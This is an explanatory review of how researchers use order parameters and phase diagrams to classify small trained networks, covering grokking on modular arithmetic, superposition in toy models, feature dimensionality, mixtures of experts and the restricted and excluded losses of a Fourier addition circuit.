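# Choosing order parameters that classify mechanisms in training-condition sweeps

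## What is an order parameter, and what does a phase diagram of trained networks claim?

A training-condition sweep is a set of training runs that differ in one or more chosen conditions, such as the amount of training data or the width of the network. Researchers who study how small neural networks learn use sweeps to find out which conditions produce which kind of network. They train at least one network at every setting, measure a number for each, and colour a grid by the result. The grid is a phase diagram, the conditions along its axes are control parameters, and the number they use to sort the networks is an order parameter. These terms come from physics, where they describe how matter changes between states such as liquid and gas.

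Two networks can give the same answers on their training data through different internal computations, or mechanisms. A map of which mechanism arises under which training conditions would be a large step towards predicting what training produces, but a given phase diagram may not show this.

### Mapping a small task

Modular addition is a common test bed. The network receives two whole numbers a and b, each between 0 and p − 1, and has to output the remainder of a + b after division by p. There are only p² possible input pairs, so a researcher can train on a random subset of them and test on the rest. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, gives a small example with p = 5, in which the training examples are 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2. A lookup table can reproduce all three but has no output for 2 + 4, whereas a network that computes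 the rule reproduces them and also outputs 1 for 2 + 4.

Networks that train on part of such a table sometimes fit the training examples early, fail on unseen ones for a long time, and then learn to answer those correctly too. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. Its timing often depends on weight decay, a setting that shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each update. Once the network fits its training examples, the error changes the weights little, but weight decay continues to favour solutions with smaller weights. Grokking can also happen without weight decay. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, reproduced it with weight decay set to zero.

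In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) drew the four-colour map that Tian and colleagues later adapted. For each combination of learning rate (the size of each weight update) and weight decay, they counted the steps a network needed to pass 90% accuracy on the training examples and on held-out examples. If the network passed both marks within 100,000 steps, they called the result comprehension when the marks were less than 1,000 steps apart and grokking when the gap was longer. They called it memorisation if the network passed only the training mark, and confusion if it passed neither.

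Tian and colleagues used the same four labels for two-layer transformers trained on a harder table, x to the power y modulo 1997. Each cell of their grid is one network trained with one learning rate and one weight decay between 0 and 9. They repeated the grid for larger and larger parts of the table, from operands below 97 up to the full 1997. Memorisation cells became rarer and then disappeared, while comprehension cells appeared and became more common. No cell showed grokking with modulus 1997, but grokking reappeared at intermediate sizes with modulus 997.

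The two papers use the same names but different cut-offs. In the 2026 version, a network must reach 95% accuracy by the end of training, and a run counts as grokking if held-out accuracy was still under 50% when training accuracy reached 95%. So a network that finishes its 100,000 steps with 99% training accuracy and 92% held-out accuracy is classed as memorising under the 2026 rule but as generalising under the 2022 rule.

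The result of a training run can depend on its seed, the random number that fixes the initial weights and other random choices. Tian and colleagues gave every cell of a grid the same seed and the same initial weights. This prevents random differences between cells, but nobody can tell from the map whether another seed would move the boundary. To save computing time, once two successive weight-decay values produced confusion, they also labelled the remaining cells at that learning rate "confusion" without training them. By contrast, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, trained 50 seeds at each of 130 settings of a modular addition sweep.

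### Magnets, boiling water and infinite size

A phase, in physics, is a regime in which the large-scale behaviour of a system stays qualitatively the same while conditions vary a little. Water at 40°C and water at 60°C are both liquid. Hohm (2026), in *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks*, works through the case of a simple magnet. It consists of N atoms, each with a spin of +1 or −1, and every spin tends to align with every other. The control parameter is the temperature T, and the order parameter is the magnetisation m, the average of all the spins. For a very large magnet, in units that put the critical temperature at 1, m has to satisfy

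m = tanh(m / T).

When T is above 1, the only solution is m = 0, because heat scrambles the spins and they cancel. When T is below 1, two more solutions appear, one positive and one negative, and the magnet settles into one of these two. The magnetisation is therefore zero in the hot phase and non-zero in the cold phase.

As the magnet cools through T = 1, the magnetisation grows from zero without a jump, although its slope changes abruptly there. Physicists call this a continuous, or second-order, transition. Boiling is a first-order transition, because the volume of a given mass of water jumps to a far larger value at the boiling point. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) defines a crossover as a rapid change that stays smooth even in the limit of a very large system. On a plot of one finite system, a crossover can look exactly like a transition.

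These definitions refer to size because, as Hohm explains, no finite system has a true discontinuity. Its thermodynamic quantities all derive from a sum of finitely many smooth terms, one for each arrangement of its parts, and such a sum is itself smooth. Strictly speaking, this applies even to a freezing bucket of water, but with some 10²⁵ molecules, the curve is so steep that it is a jump for all practical purposes. The infinite limit is a way to find where such steepness occurs.

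Lavie and colleagues show how the transition steepens as the system grows. If two states compete and one has a lower penalty per unit of size, by an amount Δ, the odds in its favour are roughly exp(ΛΔ), where Λ measures the size of the system. With Δ = 0.01, the odds are 1.1 to 1 at Λ = 10 and about 22,000 to 1 at Λ = 1,000. As the control parameter slowly moves Δ from just below zero to just above it, the small system shifts gradually from one state to the other, while the large one switches almost at once. The switch is a true jump only at infinite Λ.

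A sweep of networks does not come with a defined infinite-size limit. Tian and colleagues trained transformers of width 128, and their grid doesn't indicate whether the width, the depth, the number of training examples or the modulus should grow towards infinity. These choices may give different answers. Bi and colleagues argue against using width, depth or parameter count because changing them changes the model, so they enlarge p instead. They concede that at fixed width, a large enough p would strain the network's capacity and shift the bottleneck. Some such choice is necessary because a steep curve at one size could be either a transition or a crossover. Telling them apart requires finite-size scaling, which compares the same change at several sizes.

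Theory occasionally supplies the missing limit. Lavie and colleagues analysed a one-layer network that learns to copy the previous symbol in a sequence through attention, the operation a transformer uses to weight the symbols it combines. Their control parameter is the amount of training data, and their two order parameters are the strength of uniform attention to all positions and the strength of attention to the previous position alone. With standard softmax attention, copying appears through a first-order transition at about 300 training sequences. With a simplified linear attention, uniform attention appears through a continuous transition, and copying then grows through a crossover.

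### An order parameter for networks

Most sweeps have no theory of this sort behind them, and Zhao proposes to use the physical terms operationally. In Zhao's definition, an order parameter is a scalar statistic m(θ) of a network with weights θ that is small in one regime and large in another:

m(θ) ≈ 0 ⇒ memorising; m(θ) ≈ 1 ⇒ structured rule.

One of Zhao's examples is the network's alignment with particular Fourier modes, the regular waves that can be used to build a compact solution to modular addition. Another is a score for a specific circuit's causal contribution.

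Zhao also advises choosing an order parameter that differs from the metric whose change it is supposed to explain. If only test accuracy changes, the transition may be a property of the benchmark. If Fourier alignment changes before test accuracy rises, there is some reason to think that the computation inside the network has changed. By this standard, the four-colour maps have no independent order parameter, because they sort networks by accuracy, which is also what they describe.

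The advice is sound, but using the definition means inferring the regime from the number, and researchers have to establish that this inference holds. For example, Tian and colleagues split the modular addition table so that a + b and b + a were either both in training or both held out. Held-out accuracy stayed low and the network never grokked. A Fourier analysis still showed several frequencies standing out from the rest, though much more weakly than in a network that had grokked. From the number alone, we can't tell whether a fragment of the rule was present but useless or the measure responds to something else.

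Other sweeps classify networks by the geometry of their features. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, typically as a direction in a layer's activation space. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. For example, a two-dimensional layer can store two features at right angles without interference, or five features spaced 72° apart with some interference. The regimes in these sweeps are "one feature per dimension" and "several features per dimension". Zhao's definition has the same form here and requires the same kind of evidence.

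### Final networks and stages of training

Researchers also use the word "phase" for stages within a single training run. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, divided one network's training on modular addition into memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup. Memorisation took the first 1,400 epochs, or passes through the training data. During circuit formation, the components that compute the rule took shape while the training and test losses stayed flat. The team tracked this formation with restricted loss, which measures performance with only those components, and excluded loss, which measures performance without them. During cleanup, the weights shrank sharply and the test loss suddenly fell. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023) applies the names confusion, memorisation and comprehension to stages of a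 run, and notes that earlier work had used them for regions of a diagram.

A sweep of final networks has no time axis. Neighbouring cells represent separate networks, so no network crosses the boundary between them. A run that groks does pass through a period of high training accuracy and low held-out accuracy, and a researcher who stopped it then would have to label its cell "memorisation". Training length is therefore a control parameter even when it is on neither axis. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, for example, a network that would generalise at step 150,000 counts as memorising because the count ends at 100,000. A sudden fall in test loss during one run and a sharp boundary in a sweep are separate findings, and neither is evidence for the other.

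### Three claims that one map can make

Suppose a researcher publishes a grid with a clean line between a dark region and a pale one. The weakest claim one could draw from it is that the measurement differs between the two sides, which enough networks and seeds can settle. A stronger claim is that the measurement changes sharply at the line, so that the line marks a transition rather than a convenient place to divide a gradual change. The colours alone can't show this, because a two-colour grid has a clean line wherever the measurement crosses the cut-off, even if it changes slowly there. The strongest claim is that networks on the two sides compute their answers in different ways.

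A sharp change is neither necessary nor sufficient for a new mechanism. In the linear attention that Lavie and colleagues studied, the network goes from pooling all positions equally to copying one of them, a clear change of mechanism that happens through a gradual crossover. Zhao points out that a pass-or-fail score can jump when a smoothly improving quantity crosses the pass mark. To support claims about mechanism, Zhao calls for interventions, such as deleting the proposed circuit and checking that the ability disappears.

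The grids of Tian and colleagues support the claim about measurement, at least for the one seed they used. As the table grows, fewer networks end with high training accuracy and low held-out accuracy. Tian and colleagues present the grids as an approximate, indirect probe, not as a test of sharpness. The grids also don't establish a mechanism, because "memorisation" in the legend refers to a pair of accuracies, and no one has inspected those networks and found a lookup table.

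## Do features per dimension mark distinct phases of superposition?

A much-copied phase diagram in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sorts networks by how they store features. It comes from a network small enough to analyse on paper. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained networks to compress n numbers, called features, into m < n hidden dimensions and then reconstruct all n. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active.

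The network has a single weight matrix W, whose column Wᵢ is the direction that represents feature i, and one bias per output. It computes

h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the average of

L = Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where the importance Iᵢ sets the cost of an error on feature i.

This set-up avoids a difficulty with the modular addition maps, because the researchers chose the features themselves and can read from W how the network stores them. The network represents feature i if the length of Wᵢ is about 1, and doesn't if it is near 0. If two columns of W are not at right angles, activity in one feature leaks into the reconstruction of the other, which is the interference that comes with superposition.

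Without the ReLU, interference from an extra feature always adds more loss than representing the feature removes, so a linear network keeps the m most important features and drops the rest. The ReLU can remove some of this interference when two features point in opposite directions, which Elhage and colleagues call an antipodal pair. When only one of them is active, its leakage into the other's output is negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero. The pair makes errors only when both features are active, which happens with probability p², so the added loss is small for rare features. With five features of varying importance in two dimensions, the networks stored two features at right angles when all features were dense, four features in two antipodal pairs at 80% sparsity, and all five as a pentagon at 90%.

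The network can therefore ignore a feature, store it in superposition, or give it a dimension of its own. The phase diagram shows where each outcome occurs.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two features and one hidden dimension. Feature 1 has importance 1 and feature 2 has importance r. Elhage and colleagues compared three candidate networks: W = (1, 0), which ignores feature 2; W = (0, 1), which ignores feature 1; and W = (1, −1), the antipodal pair. The loss of each network can be calculated in a few lines.

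If the network ignores feature 2, it reconstructs feature 1 perfectly, and its best output for feature 2 is the constant p/2, the feature's average. The remaining error is the variance of feature 2. Since the average of x₂² is p/3, the loss is

r(p/3 − p²/4).

In the antipodal pair, the hidden value is x₁ − x₂. With zero bias, the two outputs are x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, with zero in place of whichever is negative. If at most one feature is active, both outputs are exact. If both are active, each output falls short by the smaller of the two values. For instance, inputs of 0.7 and 0.3 produce outputs of 0.4 and 0, so both errors are 0.3. The square of the smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 1/6, so the loss is

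(1 + r)p²/6.

For r up to 1, it is never better to ignore feature 1 than to ignore feature 2, so only these two losses matter. They are equal when

p = 4r/(2 + 5r).

The antipodal pair has a lower loss than ignoring feature 2 when features are active less often than this, and a higher loss when they are active more often. At r = 1 the boundary is at p = 4/7, or about 0.57. For r above 1, the feature to ignore is feature 1, and the same steps put the boundary at p = 4/(5 + 2r).

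When r = 1/2, the boundary is at p = 4/9. At p = 0.5, ignoring feature 2 gives a loss of 0.052, and storing the pair gives 0.063. At p = 0.4, the losses are 0.047 and 0.040. At the boundary, both are 0.049. The best achievable loss is therefore continuous, but it has a kink at the boundary, where its slope against p changes from 2/9 just below to 1/18 just above. The squared length of W₂ jumps from 0 to 1 as p falls through 4/9. A kink in a continuous loss, together with a jump in the order parameter, is the pattern of a first-order transition.

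A network with two weights can have a phase change because we consider only the arrangement with the lowest loss, and the lower of two smooth curves can have a kink whatever the system's size. The rule that finite systems have no true discontinuities applies to averages over all of a system's arrangements. Elhage and colleagues use "phase change" to mean any discontinuous change, including one in a finite system.

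A bigger worry is that the derivation compares only three networks. The antipodal pair does slightly better with a small positive bias than with zero bias, because its outputs are too low whenever both features are active. Using that bias moves the boundary to a slightly larger p. The derivation also leaves out other candidates, such as the network with both weights equal to 1/√2. Each of its outputs is half the sum of the two features, and at r = 1 its loss is p/3 − p²/4. This is the same loss as ignoring a feature, even though the squared length of W₂ is 1/2. So the calculation proves that the best of the three candidates changes abruptly, but not that the best of all possible networks does.

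The list of candidates also matters in larger cases. For three features in two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues compared four candidates but left out the triangle, in which all three features share the plane, even though triangles appear in their larger networks.

### Ten networks at every point

Trained networks provide a check on the calculation because they are not limited to its three solutions. For each combination of sparsity and importance, Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the other nine. They coloured each point on a map by the length of the extra feature's column and by its overlap with the other feature. All three solutions appear on the map, and the team interpreted the borders between them as a real phase change.

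The averaging makes those borders hard to interpret. Suppose that, at some point on the map, five of the nine networks ignore feature 2 and four store it in an antipodal pair. Its squared length is 0 in five networks and 1 in four, so the average is 0.44 and the point gets an intermediate colour, even though no single network has an intermediate value. Nine networks that all had a squared length of 0.44 would produce the same colour. A blurred border on an averaged map could therefore come from a sharp switch whose position varies between runs or from a gradual change inside every network.

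A researcher can instead keep only the lowest-loss network at each point. This removes the blends, but the map then describes the best solution from ten attempts, which may not be the one training usually reaches.

### Dimensions per feature

The two-feature map follows one feature. To describe a whole network with one number, Elhage and colleagues used dimensions per feature,

D* = m / ‖W‖²,

where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squares of all the weights. This is also the sum of the squared lengths of all the columns, so if represented features have length 1 and the others have length 0, it equals the number of represented features. The inverse of D* is features per dimension.

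"Toy Models of Superposition" describes networks trained with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions at many levels of sparsity. As the features became sparser, D*, the number of dimensions per feature, fell with plateaus at 1 and 1/2. On the lower plateau, which covered a wide range of sparsity, the weights arranged features in antipodal pairs, with two features to each dimension. This is decent evidence of a distinct storage scheme, because if networks could change gradually from one scheme to the next, there would be no reason for D* to level off at exactly 1/2.

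Between the plateaus, different arrangements of features can give the same D*. Suppose that 15 of the 30 dimensions hold one feature each and the other 15 hold antipodal pairs. The network then stores 45 features, and D* = 30/45 = 2/3. If the network instead arranges its features in 15 triangles, each in its own plane, it also stores 45 features, and D* is again 2/3.

Elhage and colleagues resolved this with a measure for each feature, its dimensionality:

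Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)².

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including i. The denominator measures how many features share the direction of feature i. A unit-length feature at right angles to all others has Dᵢ = 1. In an antipodal pair, Dᵢ = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In a triangle, each of the other two features adds 1/4 to the denominator, so Dᵢ = 1/1.5 = 2/3. The network with single features and pairs therefore has values of 1 and 1/2, while every feature in the network of triangles has a value of 2/3.

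The team plotted Dᵢ for every feature in the sweep and found that the values clustered even where the D* curve was smooth. The clusters were at 3/4 (tetrahedra), 2/3 (triangles), 1/2 (pairs), 2/5 (pentagons), 3/8 (square antiprisms, which hold eight features in three dimensions) and 0 (features that the network ignored).

The number of phases in the toy model depends on the measure used. Checking only whether D* is below 1 gives two phases, the map of fates gives three, and feature dimensionality gives at least six, which a finer measure might split further. Elhage and colleagues compare this to ice, which is one phase in everyday speech but has many crystal structures. Bayesian analyses of the same toy model avoid choosing a measure by looking for phases in the probability distribution over weights.

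The clusters also raise a problem for any map that gives each network a single label, because "triangle" and "pair" are labels for features, and one network can contain both. For example, five features can share three dimensions as a triangular bipyramid, with three forming a triangle in one plane and two forming an antipodal pair at right angles to it. The three features in the triangle then have Dᵢ = 2/3, and the two in the pair have Dᵢ = 1/2. Elhage and colleagues observed such splits.

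### Counting the features in one network

Later work on the toy model often reduces W to a count of represented features, but the counting rules differ. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, count a feature as represented if its vector is longer than 1/2. They trained networks with 1,000 features of unequal frequency and 10 to 100 hidden dimensions, and varied the weight decay from −1 to 1. Their cut-off is well justified because the lengths clustered near 0 and near 1, so any cut-off in the gap would give almost the same count.

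With large weight decay, the fraction of features represented was roughly m/n, or one feature per dimension. It rose smoothly toward 1 as weight decay became small or negative. Although each feature was close to all-or-nothing, the network as a whole moved gradually from weak to strong superposition as more features joined the upper cluster, so bimodal features do not imply a sharp boundary between networks.

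At the strongly superposed end, the count stops being informative because every feature passes. The lengths there form two clusters on either side of 1, so Liu, Liu and Gore moved the cut-off to 1 and called the features above it strongly represented. The number of these features was around m²/2, capped at n. For m = 10 and n = 1,000, about 50 features pass the new cut-off, or five per dimension, while all 1,000 pass the original one. Liu, Liu and Gore acknowledge that even two groups are too simple, and that the room a feature gets may shrink continuously as the feature becomes rarer.

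For negative weight decay, Liu, Liu and Gore changed the rule so that each update pushes every feature vector towards length 1 instead of towards zero. The control parameter then acts directly on the quantity that the order parameter counts. This is harmless for their purpose, which was to learn how superposition affects the loss as networks get wider. But the changed rule is partly responsible for the strong superposition at that end of the sweep, so we can't use it as evidence that the data alone would lead a network there.

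Two recent papers use other rules. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) computes a participation ratio of the vectors' lengths, which equals k when k vectors are equally long and the rest have zero length. It then sorts networks into three classes: those that can avoid superposition (a ratio of at most m), those with partial representation (between m and n), and those with full representation (n). *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) classifies each feature by its dimensionality. A feature is dedicated above 0.9 and superposed from 0.1 to 0.9. Below 0.1, it is dropped if its squared length is also under 0.1 and "diffusely shared" otherwise.

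These rules can give completely different results for the same network. When all features are dense and equally important, no direction is better than any other, and a network can spread 400 features evenly over 30 dimensions. Such even arrangements exist because of a theorem about how a layer can divide its dimensions, proved in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022). Each column then has a squared length of 30/400 = 0.075, and the measures have the following values.

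| Measure | Value | Natural reading |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions per feature, m/‖W‖² | 1 | One feature per dimension |
| Feature dimensionality, Dᵢ | 0.075 for every feature | Each feature has under a tenth of a dimension |
| Number of features longer than 1/2 | 0 | The network represents nothing |
| Participation ratio | 400 | Full representation |

The cut-offs in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* would class all 400 features as dropped, although together they fill every dimension. The value of 1 in the top row is the upper plateau in the sweep of Elhage and colleagues. They point out that a network in this dense regime represents arbitrary directions rather than individual features, which is why their plot of Dᵢ has no cluster at 1. The plateau shows that the network uses all its dimensions without overlap, but not that 30 of the 400 features have a dimension each.

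The counts agree when every length is close to 0 or 1, which a histogram of the lengths can show. It also helps to check that training has finished, because a feature that a network has not yet separated from the others can have the same dimensionality as one in stable superposition. The first sweep in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* included under-trained networks with 20 features and 20 hidden dimensions. No feature needed to share a dimension, but 8% of features at 95% sparsity and 82% at 99% sparsity counted as superposed.

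### From a pentagon to two pairs

Clusters in a scatter plot suggest separate solutions. A more direct test is to move a network from one arrangement to another and watch the loss. Elhage and colleagues did this with five features in two dimensions. They started with each feature active 5% of the time, where the best arrangement is a regular pentagon, and then varied how often one feature was active.

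At first the pentagon only changed shape. The other features moved away from the feature when it was active more often and closer to it when it was active less often. But once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, two antipodal pairs replaced the pentagon, with the rare feature at zero. That feature's dimensionality therefore changes smoothly and then drops to zero.

Training often got stuck in the worse of the two arrangements, so the team had to fit each model several times to find the best solution. The stuck networks also provided the best evidence in the paper. Plotting them made it possible to trace the loss for the pentagon and the loss for the two pairs on both sides of the switch, and the two curves cross where the best solution changes. Both arrangements therefore exist under the same training conditions, and the jump comes from a reversal in which one has the lower loss,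 not from the colour scale or from averaging over runs.

These stuck networks can make a sweep misleading. A map of the lowest-loss solutions would have a sharp boundary where the loss curves cross. If each cell came from a single training run, the map would instead show both arrangements on both sides of that boundary, in proportions that depend on the optimiser.

The pentagon also shows that D* can miscount features. A network in this arrangement uses a slightly negative bias to suppress interference, and it lengthens the feature vectors to compensate for the bias. If each vector's squared length were 1.1, the five features would contribute 5.5 to ‖W‖², and D* would be 0.36 instead of 0.4. Feature dimensionality would remain at 2/5, because it doesn't change when all the vectors grow by the same factor.

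### The same measure on a different task

Scherlis and colleagues applied feature dimensionality, which they call capacity, to a network that must compute a weighted sum of its squared inputs, Σ vᵢxᵢ², rather than reconstruct the inputs. Here vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The network has fewer hidden neurons than inputs, and each neuron squares the value it receives. The network's loss is simple enough that they could solve exactly for every feature's best capacity, without listing candidate solutions.

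The answer depends on the kurtosis k of the inputs, which is the average fourth power of a feature after rescaling to variance 1. Sparser features have a higher k. When k is below 3, each increase in a feature's capacity helps more than the last, so the best allocation gives some features a whole dimension and the others nothing. If a feature's importance rises above that of the competing features, its capacity jumps from 0 to 1. When k is above 3, each increase helps less than the last, so it is better for features to share dimensions.

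Consider six features in three dimensions, five of them with importance 1, and set k to 13. For inputs drawn from a uniform distribution, this corresponds to features that are active about 14% of the time. According to the formulas of Scherlis and colleagues, the sixth feature gets no capacity until its importance V reaches 0.25. From there until V = 2, its capacity is

4.2V/(5 + V) − 0.2,

which is 1/2 at V = 1 and reaches 1 at V = 2. The feature goes from ignored to superposed to dedicated without a jump anywhere. The curve does have corners at V = 0.25 and V = 2, so the superposed region has definite edges, but a researcher who measured only capacity near an edge would find very little difference between the two sides.

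Scherlis and colleagues also drew both maps numerically for quadratic, ReLU and GELU (a smoothed relative of ReLU) activation functions. The reconstruction networks of Elhage and colleagues had a large region in which capacity stayed close to 1/2. The networks that compute squares had no such region, and their capacity rose steadily from 0 to 1.

Their explanation is geometric. In a reconstruction network, the features split into small groups that do not interfere with one another, and in an efficient arrangement the capacities within each group must add up to a whole number. The two features in an antipodal pair, for example, share one dimension, an average of half a dimension each. In a network that computes squares, all the superposed features form one large group, which can divide its capacity in any proportion. The plateau at 1/2 therefore results from the task and the architecture.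 A cut-off at, say, 0.9 would label both networks "superposition", even though the first has a plateau and the second has a ramp.

The full map of the squaring network has a line of jumps that ends at k = 3, where the change becomes continuous. Scherlis and colleagues note that this resembles a physical system with a critical point, but they are unsure whether the network also has anything like the critical exponents that physicists measure at such points.

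### From storing examples to storing features

Elhage and colleagues trained all their networks on unlimited fresh data. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the same ReLU model on a fixed set of T examples and made T the control parameter. Each input had 10,000 features at 99.9% sparsity and was rescaled to length 1. They gave most of their networks only two hidden dimensions so that they could plot the results.

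With few examples, the hidden vectors of the T training examples, h = Wx, formed the corners of a regular polygon, while the columns of W looked scattered. The network was storing the examples themselves in superposition. To measure this, Henighan and colleagues extended the definition of dimensionality to training examples by replacing the feature vectors with the hidden vectors. They found that each example had a dimensionality of 2/T, as expected for a regular polygon in two dimensions.

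With many examples, five features instead formed a pentagon, the network largely ignored the other 9,995, and the dimensionality of each example was small. Among toy-model sweeps, this one comes closest to mapping mechanisms, because it runs from a network that stores a compressed record of particular examples to one that stores features that can occur in any new input.

Seeing this also requires two order parameters. Feature dimensionality is low at small T, which on its own could mean that the network has learned nothing. The values are also hard to interpret without knowing which vectors went into the formula. With T = 5, each stored example has a dimensionality of 2/5, the same as each feature in an ideal pentagon.

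The real pentagons had Dᵢ values noticeably below 2/5. Henighan and colleagues attribute this to the many features that the network barely represents, each of which adds a little to the denominator of Dᵢ. A rough calculation shows that this is plausible. In an ideal pentagon with vectors of length 1, the denominator is 2.5. If the other 9,995 vectors point in random directions and are only 1% as long, together they add about 0.5, and Dᵢ drops from 0.40 to 0.33. The value that marks a pentagon therefore depends on how many other features the experimenter includes.

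Between the two ends, Henighan and colleagues found neither clean polygons of examples nor clean pentagons of features. They describe this middle regime as messier and harder to interpret, and the test loss has a bump there. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, replicated the sweep in a comment published with the paper and found that some networks in this regime learn the general features but lose them before training ends.

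Jermyn's replication found the same three regimes with different boundaries. The middle regime began at about 100 examples instead of about 700, and the feature-storing regime at about 20,000 instead of 5,000. Test loss in the middle regime also reached 5,000, compared with about 1.01 in the original. Neither side could find the cause. Henighan and colleagues suspected a difference in the training settings, and replied that they cared whether the transition exists, not exactly where it occurs. That is reasonable for a toy problem, but a phase diagram has to show where transitions occur, and here the same recipe put one boundary at four times as many examples.

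Part of the answer may be that T is the wrong axis. Jermyn found that networks with very different sparsities began to store general features once each feature appeared about ten times in the training set (T(1 − S) ≈ 10). Changing the weight decay did not change this threshold. At 99.9% sparsity, the two disputed boundaries correspond to 5 and 20 appearances per feature, one below Jermyn's figure and one above it. The rule worked less well for networks with more hidden dimensions.

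### Adding a router

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, redrew the original map for a mixture of experts, a network in which a router sends each input to one or a few of several sub-networks, called experts. Each expert was a toy model with its own matrix W, and the router sent each input to a single expert. They covered three cases (two features in one dimension, three in one, and three in two) and drew a separate map for each expert. For each cell, they trained ten models and kept the one with the lowest loss.

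The ordinary dense network, which has only one expert, showed a clear phase change in all three cases. With two or three experts, most of the sharp borders disappeared. The last feature's representation changed gradually with the feature's importance and sparsity, and the experts that differed most from the dense network had much less superposition. Each cell shows a single network, so averaging over runs cannot explain the gradual colours.

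There was one exception. In some of the maps, at sparsities between about 0.48 and 0.7, cells in which the expert ignored the feature, superposed it or gave it a dimension were mixed together. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that the different schemes have similar losses there, so none is consistently best. This would fit the crossing curves of the pentagon and the pairs. Unreliable training could also explain the mixing, since the loss varied more between neighbouring cells as the number of experts grew, which the team attributes to the instability of these models.

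They also compared features per dimension across architectures with the same total number of parameters, in a separate sweep with 100 equally important features. For each mixture, they averaged the experts' values, weighted by how often the router used each expert. The dense network rose well above one feature per dimension as the features became sparser. The mixtures stayed closer to one, and those with more experts had less superposition. So features per dimension still distinguishes the architectures, even where there are no longer sharp borders between phases.

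The two-feature calculation suggests why a router could have this effect. The boundary p = 4r/(2 + 5r) assumes that one matrix handles every input, so both features are active together with probability p². A router can send inputs with different active features to different experts. The two features then occur together at a different rate in each expert's inputs, and that rate can change as the router adapts to the sparsity and importance plotted on the map's axes.

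## Do restricted loss, excluded loss and weight norm give a network the same label?

Researchers choose the features in a toy model of superposition, but not the algorithm that a network learns for modular addition. They therefore have to reverse-engineer a trained network before they can define a direct measure of its mechanism. Nanda and colleagues did this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* and derived restricted loss and excluded loss from what they found. Weight norm, the overall size of a network's weights, is a popular alternative that is much easier to measure.

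In the run studied most closely, restricted loss, excluded loss and weight norm agree on the network's label just after it memorises its training examples and again once it has finished grokking. They disagree for thousands of epochs in between, and many networks in a sweep can still be in that period when they are measured.

### Addition on a circle

The network is a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113. It was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for 40,000 epochs with a weight decay of 1. Nanda and colleagues found that the network places every number on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles.

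For a frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wₖa, where wₖ = 2πk/113. The embedding, the first layer of weights, supplies the sine and cosine of this angle for each input. The middle layers then combine them using the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

Division by 113 needs no extra step, because adding 113 to a number brings it back to the same point on the circle. Finally, the network gives every possible answer c a score, called a logit, which is approximately a weighted sum of terms

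cos(wₖ(a + b − c)).

Each of these waves has its highest value, 1, at the correct answer.

A single frequency would give the right answer the highest score, but only by a small margin. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores separates it clearly from the right answer. The network uses five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the wrong answer about 1.4.

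The evidence for this algorithm is unusually good. The five waves explain 95% of the variance in the logits. Deleting any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss significantly, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. Deleting everything except the key frequencies cut the test loss by 70%.

### How to compute the two losses

To compute restricted and excluded loss, the researcher repeats these deletions throughout training. At a given epoch, the researcher runs the network on all 12,769 pairs and records the 113 logits for each. For every answer c, the logits form a 113-by-113 grid, which a two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites as a sum of 12,769 waves in a and b.

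To compute restricted loss, the researcher keeps the constant term and the 20 terms that make up cos(wₖ(a + b)) and sin(wₖ(a + b)) for the five key frequencies, and sets the rest to zero. To compute excluded loss, the researcher removes the key frequencies and keeps the rest. In both cases, the researcher then converts the remaining terms back into logits and computes the loss as usual.

Excluded loss uses only the training pairs. Removing a few dozen of the 12,769 Fourier terms should make little difference to a memorising network, because its stored answers should be spread over the whole spectrum. If a network instead computes its training answers with the Fourier algorithm, removing those terms makes it get them wrong. Held-out pairs would not separate the two cases, because a memorising network already gets those wrong. The choice of data matters little for restricted loss, since the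 losses on training and held-out pairs are almost identical once the other components are removed.

High excluded loss means the network relies on the key frequencies for its training answers, while low restricted loss means those frequencies would be enough on their own. A network with a half-built circuit can have high excluded loss without having low restricted loss.

Nanda and colleagues also tracked the Gini coefficient of the weights' Fourier components, which measures how sparse the weights are in the Fourier basis. It is 0 when all components are the same size and approaches 1 when a few of them make up nearly all of the total. The measures changed as follows over the three stages of the main run.

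| Measure | Memorisation (to epoch 1,400) | Circuit formation (to 9,400) | Cleanup (to 14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test loss | High | High and flat | Falls suddenly |
| Excluded loss | Falls with training loss | Rises | Levels off |
| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
| Gini coefficient | Roughly flat | Rises slowly | Rises sharply |
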